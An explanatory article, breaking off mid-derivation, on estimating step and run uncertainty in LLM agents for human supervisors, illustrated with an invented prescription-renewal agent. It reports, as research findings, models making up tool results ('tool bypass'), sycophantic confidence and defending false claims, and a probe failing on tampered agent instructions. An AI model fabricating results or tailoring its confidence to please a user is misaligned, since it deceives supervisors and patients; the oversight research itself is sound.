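# Uncertainty in autonomous AI agents: estimating it at each step and showing it to human supervisors

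## Agents, decision points and what confidence means

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as tool calls, searches, messages and changes to records. In most current agents, a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text, picks an action, reads the result, and picks the next one. Any of these actions can be wrong. Estimating an agent's uncertainty means estimating the probability of such an error, ideally early enough for someone to intervene.

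Most methods for producing such a number assume that a model gets one question and gives one answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, gathered 120 papers on the subject and found hardly any about agents before 2024, a clear rise through 2025 and fast growth since. The shift to agents matters because an early mistake can stay hidden while later actions build on it, and the finished result may still look orderly.

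### A prescription renewal in five steps

One invented example runs through everything that follows. (Pilots with real prescriptions come up later, in the section on clinical warnings.) A clinic lets an agent handle repeat prescriptions. A patient writes in asking for more of "my blood pressure tablets", and the agent then

1. identifies the patient,
2. reads the chart,
3. checks for interactions with the patient's other drugs,
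4. chooses a dose,
5. issues the renewal.

Each item on the list is a step, or decision point, which consists of one action and the information the agent had when choosing it. The whole sequence from the patient's message to the issued renewal, including whatever the chart and the drug database returned, is a run (researchers often write "trajectory"). The supervisor is the clinician who is responsible for the renewals and can approve, correct or stop them.

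The information belongs in the definition of a step because an agent sees only part of its surroundings. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the log of the interaction so far, which the agent can read in full, from the state of the underlying database, which it can see only through tool calls. The clinic's records are in that database, so if the agent never requests last week's kidney test, the test cannot affect its choice of dose.

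A clinician with a dozen renewals a day could read every step, but that stops working as tasks get longer and agents more numerous. By May 2026 the strongest agents succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 16 hours, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update that November, added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a person retracing each action would fall behind even one agent.

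People often run more than one agent at once. At OpenAI, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four running simultaneously by mid-October 2026, and the agents worked a combined 46 hours or so per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour working days). These are OpenAI's own figures, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code to serve models. A supervisor therefore has to choose what to check, and an agent's overall track record is a poor guide because success varies so much between tasks.

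### Confidence in an action, confidence in a run

Confidence is an estimated probability that an agent's single action, or its whole run, is correct. At step 4, the renewal agent might be 97% confident in its choice of 10 mg. That figure estimates only whether 10 mg suits the patient whose chart is open, given what the chart contains. Confidence in the run is the estimated probability that the renewal will be right for the person who wrote in, so it has to account for the chance that the agent opened the wrong chart at step 1.

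Lin and colleagues write step confidence as c(aₜ, hₜ₋₁), a function of the action at step t and the history before it. They write run confidence as R̂(hₜ), an estimate of the probability of final success based on everything up to and including step t. Run confidence can therefore change even when the agent has made no mistake. An incomplete chart should lower it, and a reply from the patient that clarifies which tablets she means should raise it. Oh and colleagues describe the same pattern in an agent that books flights. Early doubt about dates or budget should lead the agent to ask a question, and the answers can then make it reasonable to book.

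A run can succeed despite a wrong step. If the agent opens the record of another patient with the same surname in step 1, then notices that the date of birth does not match and searches again, the renewal can still be fine. The renewal can also be harmful even though every step was sensible given the available information, for example because the chart lacked the kidney result. Whether the dose step was "correct" in that case depends on how the term is defined, so anyone who reports how well an agent's step confidence performs has to define it first. A supervisor also cannot calculate confidence in the run by multiplying the confidences of its steps, even when each of those is accurate, as the section on combining uncertainty explains.

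Step confidence helps the clinician find which step to check, while run confidence helps them decide whether to let the renewal go out at all. A low score of either kind is more useful before step 5, because after that step the prescription is already at the pharmacy.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A confidence of 60% does not show why the agent is uncertain, and the right response depends on the reason. Researchers usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge and which more information could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or chance in the case itself.

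The patient's "blood pressure tablets" might be either of two drugs on her list. More pharmacological knowledge won't show which one she means, so the agent should ask her. If the model instead has little information about a recently licensed drug that she also takes, asking her won't help, and the agent should look the drug up or pass the decision to a pharmacist. Ambiguity in a request is a form of aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks tend to describe as irreducible, but an agent that can message the patient can resolve it once she replies.

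The division has an exact form. Imagine all the versions of a model that the training data would support, each giving its own probabilities for the answer. Then, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty,

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each version + disagreement between versions

or, in symbols, H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x), where x is the input, y the answer, θ the version of the model, and E an average over versions. The within-version term is aleatoric and the disagreement term is epistemic. Take just two equally plausible versions and the question whether 10 mg is right. If both versions put the probability at 50%, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If one version gives 100% and the other gives 0%, the average is still 50% and the total uncertainty is the same, but now all of it is epistemic, and a good reference book might remove it.

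A clinic, however, runs only one version of the model. With no other versions to disagree with it, the epistemic term drops to zero, and the formula counts the model's ignorance as chance. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as small ensembles of adapted models. A single model's internal states do seem to reflect the difference between ignorance and chance. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small classifiers used a model's internal states to separate questions that have no answer from questions that a larger model could answer.

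Agents add sources of uncertainty that do not fit neatly into the aleatoric and epistemic categories, such as their tools. An interaction database may be out of date, or it may time out and return an empty list, which looks the same as a finding of no interactions. The agent should verify such a result by repeating the query or checking another source. When the empty list arrives, the uncertainty is aleatoric from the agent's perspective, because it lies in the observation and a better model would not remove it. A second query might remove it, however, so the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty blurs once a system can act.

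Errors from earlier steps are harder to see. If the agent chose the wrong one of two patients with the same name, the chart is still real, the interaction check is sound for that chart, and the dose follows correctly from both. Confidence at steps 3 and 4 can be high because each step is correct given its inputs. Checking the dose again would only confirm it. It helps to undo the work back to the bad step and replan from there, or to bring in the supervisor before the agent issues anything.

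The last source is other agents. Suppose the clinic has a separate agent for checking drug interactions, and it reports "no significant interaction" without mentioning that it recognised only four of the patient's five drugs. The renewal agent then relies on this claim without knowing that the check was incomplete. Adding a third agent to confirm may not help much, because agents that share a training history can make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Lin and colleagues list three responses, which are weighting claims by how trustworthy they are, arbitrating between conflicting claims, and keeping dissenting views on record. The record of dissent is probably the most useful to a supervisor, who might otherwise see only the consensus and not know there was an objection to check.

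A single confidence figure combines all of this. It may be a good reason to pause, but the clinician can't tell from it whether to phone the patient, rerun the query or start again from step 1.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its actions are correct. Of the actions to which a calibrated agent gives 80% confidence, 80% prove correct, and the same holds at every other level it uses. With Y = 1 for a correct action and c for the agent's confidence in it, the condition is Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every p in use.

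Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its correct actions from its wrong ones. An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination.

Three measures recur in the literature. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts actions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct actions, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of actions. An ECE of zero is perfect. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average of (c − Y)² over all actions, where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a confident mistake raises the score a lot. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct action has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong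 one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the measures can differ. Three versions of the renewal agent each take 100 actions and get 90 right.

| Agent | Confidence, and how many were right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% on all 100 (90 right) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Varied | 95% on 80 (76 right); 70% on 20 (14 right) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
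| Overconfident | 99% on 80 (76 right); 90% on 20 (14 right) | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

The constant and the varied agent are both calibrated. If the clinician has time to check only 20 of the 100 actions, the constant agent's confidence doesn't help her choose which ones, so she picks at random and can expect to find two of the ten errors. With the varied agent, she checks the 20 actions marked 70% and finds six. Four errors remain among the actions marked 95%, so the confidence has not made the agent safe, but it lets her find three times as many errors in the same time.

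The AUROC of 0.72 comes from pairing each of the 90 correct actions with each of the 10 wrong ones, which gives 900 pairs. In 456 pairs, the correct action has 95% confidence and the wrong one 70%. In another 388, the two are equal and each pair counts as half, so the AUROC is (456 + 194) / 900, or about 0.72. The Brier scores differ by only 0.01, which looks small beside the difference between finding two errors and finding six. Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for telling easy cases from hard ones, plus a fixed part that depends only on the overall success rate. The fixed part is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for every agent in the table. The penalty is zero for both calibrated agents, and only the varied one gets a reward, which accounts for the 0.01 difference.

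The overconfident agent ranks its actions in the same order as the varied agent, so it has the same AUROC. But if the clinic requires a person to review any action below 80% confidence, the varied agent sends 20 actions for review while the overconfident agent sends none, and all ten errors go through. Discrimination is enough for a supervisor who works down a list from the least confident action, but a fixed threshold also requires calibration.

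Real agents are more reliable on some tasks than others, which leaves room for confidence estimates to discriminate between likely successes and failures. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Giving every one of those tasks 50% confidence would be roughly calibrated but would not help anyone tell them apart. An estimator that could distinguish the three groups would reach an AUROC of about 0.94, if the agent succeeds on the mixed tasks half the time. That is a ceiling for these tasks, not a forecast of what any existing method would achieve.

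ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out, and changing the bins can change which method scores best. All three measures also require knowing whether each action was correct, which is often unclear during a run. A clinic may learn that a dose was wrong only weeks later, or never. Even a calibrated agent can make many errors, for example if it always reports 50% confidence and is right half the time. Lin and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that a language model calibrated on its training text must make up some facts of the kind that appear only once in that text.

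A confidence estimate prevents an error only if someone acts on it, however well it scores on these measures. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong, as when the clinician signs off an interaction she would have caught on her own. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A high rate of agreement is not evidence of appropriate reliance, because a clinician who signed everything from the constant agent would be right 90 times out of 100 but would let through all ten errors.

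## Estimating uncertainty about a single action

When the renewal agent proposes 10 mg at step 4, the proposal doesn't show how likely it is to be right, but researchers have several ways of estimating this. Methods built for single questions carry over to a single step more easily than to a whole run because a step, like a question, has one input (the history so far) and one output (the proposed action). There is also usually a moment between the agent proposing an action and the software carrying it out. The table below draws partly on comparisons by Lin and colleagues and Oh and colleagues.

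| Method | What it needs | Extra computing per action | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the model's text | Almost none | A score for the wording of the action |
| Repeated samples | The model's text | One generation per extra sample | Agreement, or entropy over the choices |
| Stated confidence | The model's text | A few words, or one more call | A percentage |
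| Probes | The model's internal states, and past actions marked right or wrong | Almost none after training | An estimated probability of error |
| Outside checks | The proposed action, and a rule, test or second model | From trivial to one more call | Pass or fail, or a second score |
| Conformal prediction | One of the scores above, and past cases with known right actions | Whatever the score costs | A set of actions |

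### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The negative log-likelihood of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. It is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The probability of an action is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the score for an action of L tokens is the sum of their negative log-likelihoods, −(log p₁ + … + log p_L).

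Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over all the tokens the model could have written at a position. It measures how widely the model spread its probability, whichever token it ended up writing, so it can be low even when the negative log-likelihood is high. For example, if the model gives 95% to "10" and 5% to "20", and the software draws "20", the negative log-likelihood is about 3.0 and the entropy is about 0.2. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) use only the five most likely tokens at each position. They rescale those five probabilities to sum to 1, compute the entropy, divide it by log 5 and subtract the result from 1, which gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.

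Long actions get low probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together. A common correction is the geometric mean, (p₁ × … × p_L)^(1/L), but it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose the agent's instruction to the prescribing system has 12 tokens. Eleven of them, for the function name, brackets, patient number and so on, have a probability of 0.99 each, and the twelfth, the dose, has 0.70. The product is about 0.63 and the geometric mean about 0.96. A clinician who saw only the geometric mean would think the agent was nearly certain of the dose.

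The choice of which tokens to score also matters. Agents often write a paragraph of reasoning before they act, and uncertainty about how to phrase a sentence has little to do with uncertainty about a dose. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore score only the action's tokens.

Token-based scores cannot assess an action that the agent should have taken but didn't, because it has no tokens. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, examined 4,147 steps by three small models and found 311 in which the model failed to make a tool call that the task required. They counted those steps as errors but had to leave them out when comparing token-based scores with other methods. Similarly, if the renewal agent skips the interaction check at step 3, there is no query to score.

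The biggest obstacle for a clinic, though, is that it may not be able to see the probabilities. Many of the most capable models are available only as online services that send back text, and according to Oh and colleagues, most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tried 27 methods on models with public weights. They could apply only eight of them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they could not get token probabilities or internal states from those services. The clinic could give the proposed action to an open model and read its probabilities, but they would come from a model that did not choose the dose.

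Token probabilities can be unreliable even when a developer provides them. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to follow instructions and satisfy human raters can make its token probabilities less well calibrated.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Anyone who can send a model text can run the same step several times and count the answers. Suppose the clinic samples the renewal agent ten times at step 4, with the same chart and history each time. The agent chooses 10 mg seven times and 20 mg twice, and once it asks the clinician. (These numbers are invented too.) Agreement is the share of samples that made the most common choice, which is 0.7. The entropy of the choices is

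−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Three equally common choices would give ln 3, or about 1.10. Entropy uses more of the information than agreement does, since it would fall if all three dissenting samples had chosen 20 mg, while agreement would stay at 0.7.

Now suppose the chart lists an old dose, and the agent chooses 20 mg ten times out of ten when the right dose is 10 mg. Agreement is 1, and the entropy is −(1 × ln 1) = 0. Ten correct answers would give the same figures. Repeated sampling detects an error only if the model's choices vary, and they may not vary when the mistake comes from the chart or from something the model learned wrongly in training.

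Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, found this pattern in tool calls for calculations such as loan payments and body mass index. They ran each request three times and compared the function names and parameters to flag inconsistent calls. Flagged calls were almost always wrong. But for Qwen-7B, one of their three models, the method flagged only 45% of the wrong calls, so the model must have made the rest of its mistakes fairly consistently. Disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence that a call is wrong than agreement is that it is right.

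The number of samples limits how fine the score can be. Bhandari and Lingthep used four per step, so their agreement score can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. An agent that chooses 10 mg 70% of the time would choose it in all four samples about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and would then look certain.

Agreement also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks tokens. At zero, the model nearly always repeats itself, so agreement is close to 1 whatever the input. Bhandari and Lingthep drew their extra samples at 0.7, as did Bouchard and Chauhan. If two clinics used different settings, their agreement figures would not be comparable, even if they ran the same model on the same patients.

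The main drawback of repeated sampling is the computing it requires. Ten samples take about ten times as much as one, so drawing ten at each step of a 50-step run takes 500 generations instead of 50. Sampling a single step is at least safe, because the clinic can collect ten proposed prescriptions without issuing any of them.

### When two actions are the same

Counting answers requires a rule for which ones count as the same. For ordinary text, the best-known rule comes from semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues applied to detecting made-up answers in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In the account by Lin and colleagues, the method samples about ten answers and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, as "take one 10 mg tablet a day" and "10 mg, once daily" do. A smaller language model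 makes that judgement. The method then adds up the probability p(C) of all the answers in each group C and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C).

If token probabilities are missing, semantic entropy can be calculated from the share of sampled answers in each group instead. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 judgements. Any grouping mistake affects the score.

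Whether two sentences mean the same thing is comparatively easy to define because it depends mostly on the sentences themselves, and a general-purpose model can judge it for almost any subject. Sameness is harder to define for actions because it depends on what they do, which depends on the state of the world and the goal. Two 5 mg tablets and one 10 mg tablet deliver the same dose, but they are not equivalent for a patient who already struggles with the number of pills she takes. An agent can also send the same instruction twice, such as "repeat the last prescription", with different effects if a hospital doctor changes the dose in between. Lin and colleagues give similar cases from software, such as two differently worded database queries that return the same rows.

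So evaluators choose a rule for each task, and the choice can change the uncertainty estimate a lot. Bhandari and Lingthep count two tool calls as the same if the function names and all the arguments match, regardless of argument order. Under that rule, the ten renewal samples have an agreement of 0.7. One of the measures that Bouchard and Chauhan test compares only the type of the first action, not its arguments. At step 4, it would group 10 mg and 20 mg together as "prescribe", raising agreement to 0.9 and cutting the entropy to about 0.33 nats. The score would then no longer reflect the disagreement over the dose, which the clinician most needs to know about.

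Bouchard and Chauhan also try using another language model to judge whether two complete runs reached the same outcome. This method can recognise different routes to the same result, but the score depends on whether the model correctly identifies which differences matter.

### Stated confidence and self-review

The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. It can add a percentage to each action it proposes, or it can review the action in a separate call. Bouchard and Chauhan apply this method to whole runs, asking the model whether the run succeeded and how likely that verdict is to be right. A "yes" at 80% becomes a confidence of 0.8, and a "no" at 80% becomes 0.2. In a variant called P(True), the model has to reply "True" or "False", and the confidence is the probability it gives to the token "True", so this variant again requires token probabilities.

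Developers can train a model to state better numbers. Lin and colleagues describe work from 2022 that trained GPT-3 to minimise the squared gap between its stated confidence c and the outcome, which is the Brier score from the previous section. If an action is right with probability q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when the model states c = q. A model that exaggerated its confidence would receive a larger penalty. This holds for cases like those in the training data, but the model may not state its confidence accurately on other tasks.

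Without such training, models tend to give high, round numbers. Oh and colleagues add that stated confidence becomes inflated and less reliable as an agent's history grows and fills with noisy results, which makes it less useful late in a run. Things other than evidence can also affect the number. Lin and colleagues cite findings that a model's explanation may omit the feature that swayed its answer, and that models adapt their answers to what the user seems to prefer. A clinician who writes "10 mg looks right to me, how sure are you?" may get a higher figure than one who asks neutrally, even if the agent has the same chart in both cases.

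Asking an agent to check its own work has similar limits. In research that Lin and colleagues review, models often failed to correct errors in their reasoning without outside feedback, and they were better at fixing an error when someone pointed out where it was. Models also sometimes defended a false claim they had made earlier, even though they could recognise it as false when they saw it on its own. This suggests running the review in a fresh conversation that contains the chart and the proposed dose but not the agent's earlier argument for it.

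Xuan and colleagues, in work that Lin and colleagues discuss, found that an agent's confidence that it should call a tool can be too high while its confidence in its final answer is too low, or the reverse. For the renewal agent, whether to prescribe now or ask first is a separate question from whether 10 mg is the right dose, and a correction that makes its confidence more accurate on one could make it less accurate on the other.

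### Probes of internal states

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call a hidden state. In Qwen-7B each list has 3,584 entries. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list and predicts whether the action is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

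Pr(wrong) = σ(w · z + b),

where z is the hidden state, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ is the logistic function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The probe learns its weights from examples of right and wrong actions. Healy and colleagues made theirs from recorded conversations in which the right tool call was already known. They removed that call, had the model write its own, and saved the hidden states it produced. They then put both calls into a standard format and labelled the model's call wrong if its function name or arguments differed from the original. They repeated this for 2,411 calls per model and trained a separate probe for each model. Running such a probe adds almost no computation, because the model already produces the hidden states when it writes the call.

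A probe can read the model's internal state at different tokens and layers. Healy and colleagues combined three readings from the last layer: the start of the function name, an average over the arguments, and the closing bracket. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, read the last token of the call in every fifth layer across 18 open models, and their probes worked best in the middle and later layers. The fast software they used to run the models exposed only the last layer, so they had to pass all the saved text through a second, slower program to get the others. Bhandari and Lingthep instead read the state just before the call begins. A probe there can warn earlier but has less information, because the model has not yet written the dose.

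Probes are attractive for a case like the renewal because they can catch errors that look normal from outside. Yeats and colleagues sorted errors into types, including arguments of the right kind with a plausible but wrong value, such as 20 mg in place of 10 mg. When they trained probes on some types of error and tested them on others, many of the probes still separated right calls from wrong ones (with an AUROC above 0.75), so they had probably picked up something more general than the signs of one particular mistake. However, the tasks were short and cleanly defined, with 750 examples per model, and a patient's chart is much messier.

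A probe might also learn to detect what the agent is about to do instead of whether it should do it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple probe could tell from a model's hidden states whether a tool was necessary, even when the model then failed to act accordingly. A supervisor would want to know this. But *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) shows that hidden states also reveal whether the model is about to call a tool. Suppose most of the renewal agent's recorded errors were cases where it prescribed when it should have asked. A probe could then do well in testing by detecting that the agent was about to prescribe, but in the clinic it would flag every prescription, including the correct ones.

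A probe can also become unreliable when conditions change after training. Bhandari and Lingthep trained their probes only on ordinary runs, then tested them on runs in which someone had tampered with the agent's instructions or tools. In one of these conditions, which they call system override, the probe for the larger Qwen model did worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.43), so it tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. Token entropy scored 0.76 on the same calls. This was the only combination of model and condition in which the differences passed their main statistical test, so it doesn't show that probes generally fail under attack. Still, good results on ordinary cases are not enough reason to trust a probe when someone may be trying to manipulate the agent. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can judge actions in long runs, so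 a clinic would probably have to collect its own labelled actions.

### Checks from outside the model

Ordinary software can test for some errors, so these don't need a probability estimate. An agent that writes code can partly check whether it is correct by running it against a set of tests. The renewal system could compare the patient's date of birth with the one on the chart, confirm that the drug is on her current list, and reject any dose outside the licensed range. Each check gives a pass or a fail, and most of the work is in writing the rules.

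These checks cover only what someone thought to write down. They are good at catching malformed calls, missing arguments and functions that do not exist. Yeats and colleagues note that plausible wrong values and unnecessary calls are much harder to catch. For example, 10 mg and 20 mg may both be within the licensed range. A pass should therefore raise confidence only to the extent that the check had a real chance of failing a bad action.

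A simple log can reveal missing actions, which token probabilities cannot score. Healy and colleagues use the term "tool bypass" for cases where a model makes up a tool's result instead of using the tool. If the renewal agent reports "no interactions found" and the interaction database has no record of a query, the clinic knows that step 3 did not happen, however confident the agent sounds.

When no rule covers a question, a second model, the verifier, can score the proposed action. This takes at least one more model call, and the verifier's score needs calibrating, as the agent's does. Similar models tend to share mistakes, so the verifier is likely to be more useful if it has information the agent lacked, such as last week's kidney result or the pharmacy's dispensing record.

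### From a score to a probability or a set

Most of these methods produce scores that need to be converted before they can be read as confidence, meaning an estimated probability. An agreement of 0.7 does not mean that 10 mg has a 70% chance of being right. The clinic can use past cases to convert the score. If the agent had an agreement of about 0.7 on 200 earlier doses and 120 of them were right, then 0.7 corresponds to a confidence of 60%. Isotonic regression, a standard technique, converts all scores at once and never gives a higher score a lower confidence. The conversion can fix calibration, but it does little for discrimination, because it never moves a wrong action below a right one that scored lower. It also requires past cases that resemble the current one. Lin and colleagues point out that cases late in a run may differ from the early ones used to fit the conversion.

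Conformal prediction also uses past cases, but it returns a set of actions instead of one action with a probability. The set contains the right action with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose the clinic has 99 past renewals that it did not use to build or tune the agent, and a clinician has established the right action for each. The calculation goes as follows.

1. For each past case, sample the agent ten times and find the share of samples that chose the right action.
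2. Subtract that share from 1. This is the case's nonconformity score, which is 0 if all ten samples were right, 0.3 if seven were, and 1 if none were.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.8. This is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, score every possible action in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

In the ten-sample example, 10 mg scores 0.3, 20 mg scores 0.8 and asking the clinician scores 0.9. The set therefore contains 10 mg and 20 mg. For 95% coverage, the clinic uses the 95th score instead. If that score is 0.9, the set contains all three actions.

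In general, with n past cases and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold q̂ is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the set is C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}. If the new case is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the scores are in order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th old score. This holds even if the agent is inaccurate or its scores are uncalibrated.

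A worse agent produces larger sets. If the agent never sampled the right action in ten or more of the 99 past cases, the 90th score is 1, and the set includes every action that the system allows. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless. If such cases are rarer, the threshold stays below 1, and a new patient for whom the agent gives ten identical wrong answers gets a set containing only that wrong dose. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the set may miss the right dose for 10% of patients. The number of past cases also limits the coverage that the clinic can promise. With fewer than 99 cases, a useful set with 99% coverage is impossible, because the position of the required score is beyond the end of the list.

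The 90% is an average over patients, so coverage can differ widely between them. Suppose 80 of 100 renewals get a set with one action and 20 get a larger set. If the right action is in all of the larger sets and missing from 10 of the single-action sets, overall coverage is 90%. But the single-action sets, which look the safest, are wrong 12.5% of the time. This matters because some systems let the agent proceed when the set has one action and ask for help when it has several (a rule discussed further in the section on stopping and asking).

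The argument also assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new prescribing guideline or an update to the model breaks this assumption. It fails from the start if a clinic records the right action only for renewals that led to a complaint. Agents pose a deeper problem because their earlier choices affect which situations they meet later. Lin and colleagues review extensions that handle gradual change or limited departures from the assumption, but the standard methods do not directly cover runs in which each step depends on everything before it.

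### Clicks on a screen

Many clinics run software that an agent can't connect to directly, so the agent has to look at screenshots and click as a person would. Each click involves two kinds of uncertainty. Grounding uncertainty is doubt about whether the agent has found the right element on the screen, such as the "Renew" button in the row for the 10 mg tablets. Decision uncertainty is doubt about whether clicking that element is the right action. Lin and colleagues point out that researchers can't distinguish the two using a benchmark that records only whether the final task succeeded.

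Repeated samples can separate uncertainty about what to do from uncertainty about where to click (grounding), if the agent names its target before it clicks. Suppose that in ten samples the agent always says it wants to renew the 10 mg tablets, but its clicks fall on two different rows. The uncertainty is then in the grounding, and a closer view of the screen might help. If instead five clicks land accurately on "Renew" and five on "Message clinician", the agent can find the buttons but is unsure which to choose, and a sharper screenshot won't settle that.

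*SafeGround* (2026) measures grounding uncertainty by the spread of sampled clicks, then sets a threshold for accepting clicks, with a statistical guarantee that limits the share of accepted clicks that are wrong. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs enough samples to measure the spread. Kumar and colleagues left spread-based scores out of their main comparison because they drew only five samples per click, which they considered too few.

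Deciding which actions are the same is also difficult for clicks, which are compared by distance. Two clicks 40 pixels apart may hit the same large button, while two clicks 10 pixels apart may hit neighbouring rows in a medication list. Kumar and colleagues group clicks with a tolerance of 50 pixels, but any fixed tolerance will sometimes group clicks on two small buttons or separate clicks on one large button. Checking which element lies under each click would avoid these errors where the software provides that information.

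Conformal prediction also has a version for clicks, in which the set of actions becomes a disk around the predicted point. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the model's clicks fell from the centre of the correct element in held-out cases, and set the radius to the distance within which 90% of those clicks fell. For open models, the radius was 132 to 269 pixels on an easier set of screens and 833 to 1,547 pixels on a harder set from professional software. A disk in the larger range can cover much of a screen and many buttons, so it gives a supervisor almost no information about where the right one is.

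Varying the size of each disk with the estimated uncertainty of the click can make the disks smaller. For one model, the average radius fell from 743 to 481 pixels with coverage still close to 90%. In some cases, coverage fell below the guaranteed level. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder screens, fixed disks that should have contained the target 95% of the time did so 92.6% of the time. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the calibration cases did not match the test cases. A change in clinical guidelines would create the same kind of mismatch.

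## Combining uncertainty across the steps of a run

Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy, the clinician needs a confidence for the whole run, but most of the methods above give one only for a single action. The obvious way to combine the confidences for each step is to multiply them. If a run has 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and succeeds only when every step is right, its chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the agent reports 97% per step instead, the result is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so two points of overconfidence per step become about 18 points over the run. After 50 steps the figures are about 8% and 22%, which makes the agent's estimate nearly three times the true chance.

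### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated run

Multiplying the confidences for each step can give the wrong probability of success for the run, even if each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues prove this with an imaginary two-step agent whose success depends on a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so an agent that states 50% for each is calibrated. The product is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If instead step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, 50% is still calibrated for each step, but the run never succeeds. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those confidences can be right in both.

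The missing information is how the outcomes of the steps depend on each other. For two steps that are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

Pr(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If ρ is zero, the second term disappears and the product is correct. For two steps at 90% with a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. Depending on the correlation, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90.

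A product can still give the exact answer if it uses different probabilities. Let q be the probability that a step is right given that every earlier step was right. Multiplying these conditional probabilities always gives the chance that all the steps are right. In the example, step 2 is right 95% of the time when step 1 was right, and 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Lin and colleagues show how far the conditional probability at step k is from the ordinary one:

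qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁).

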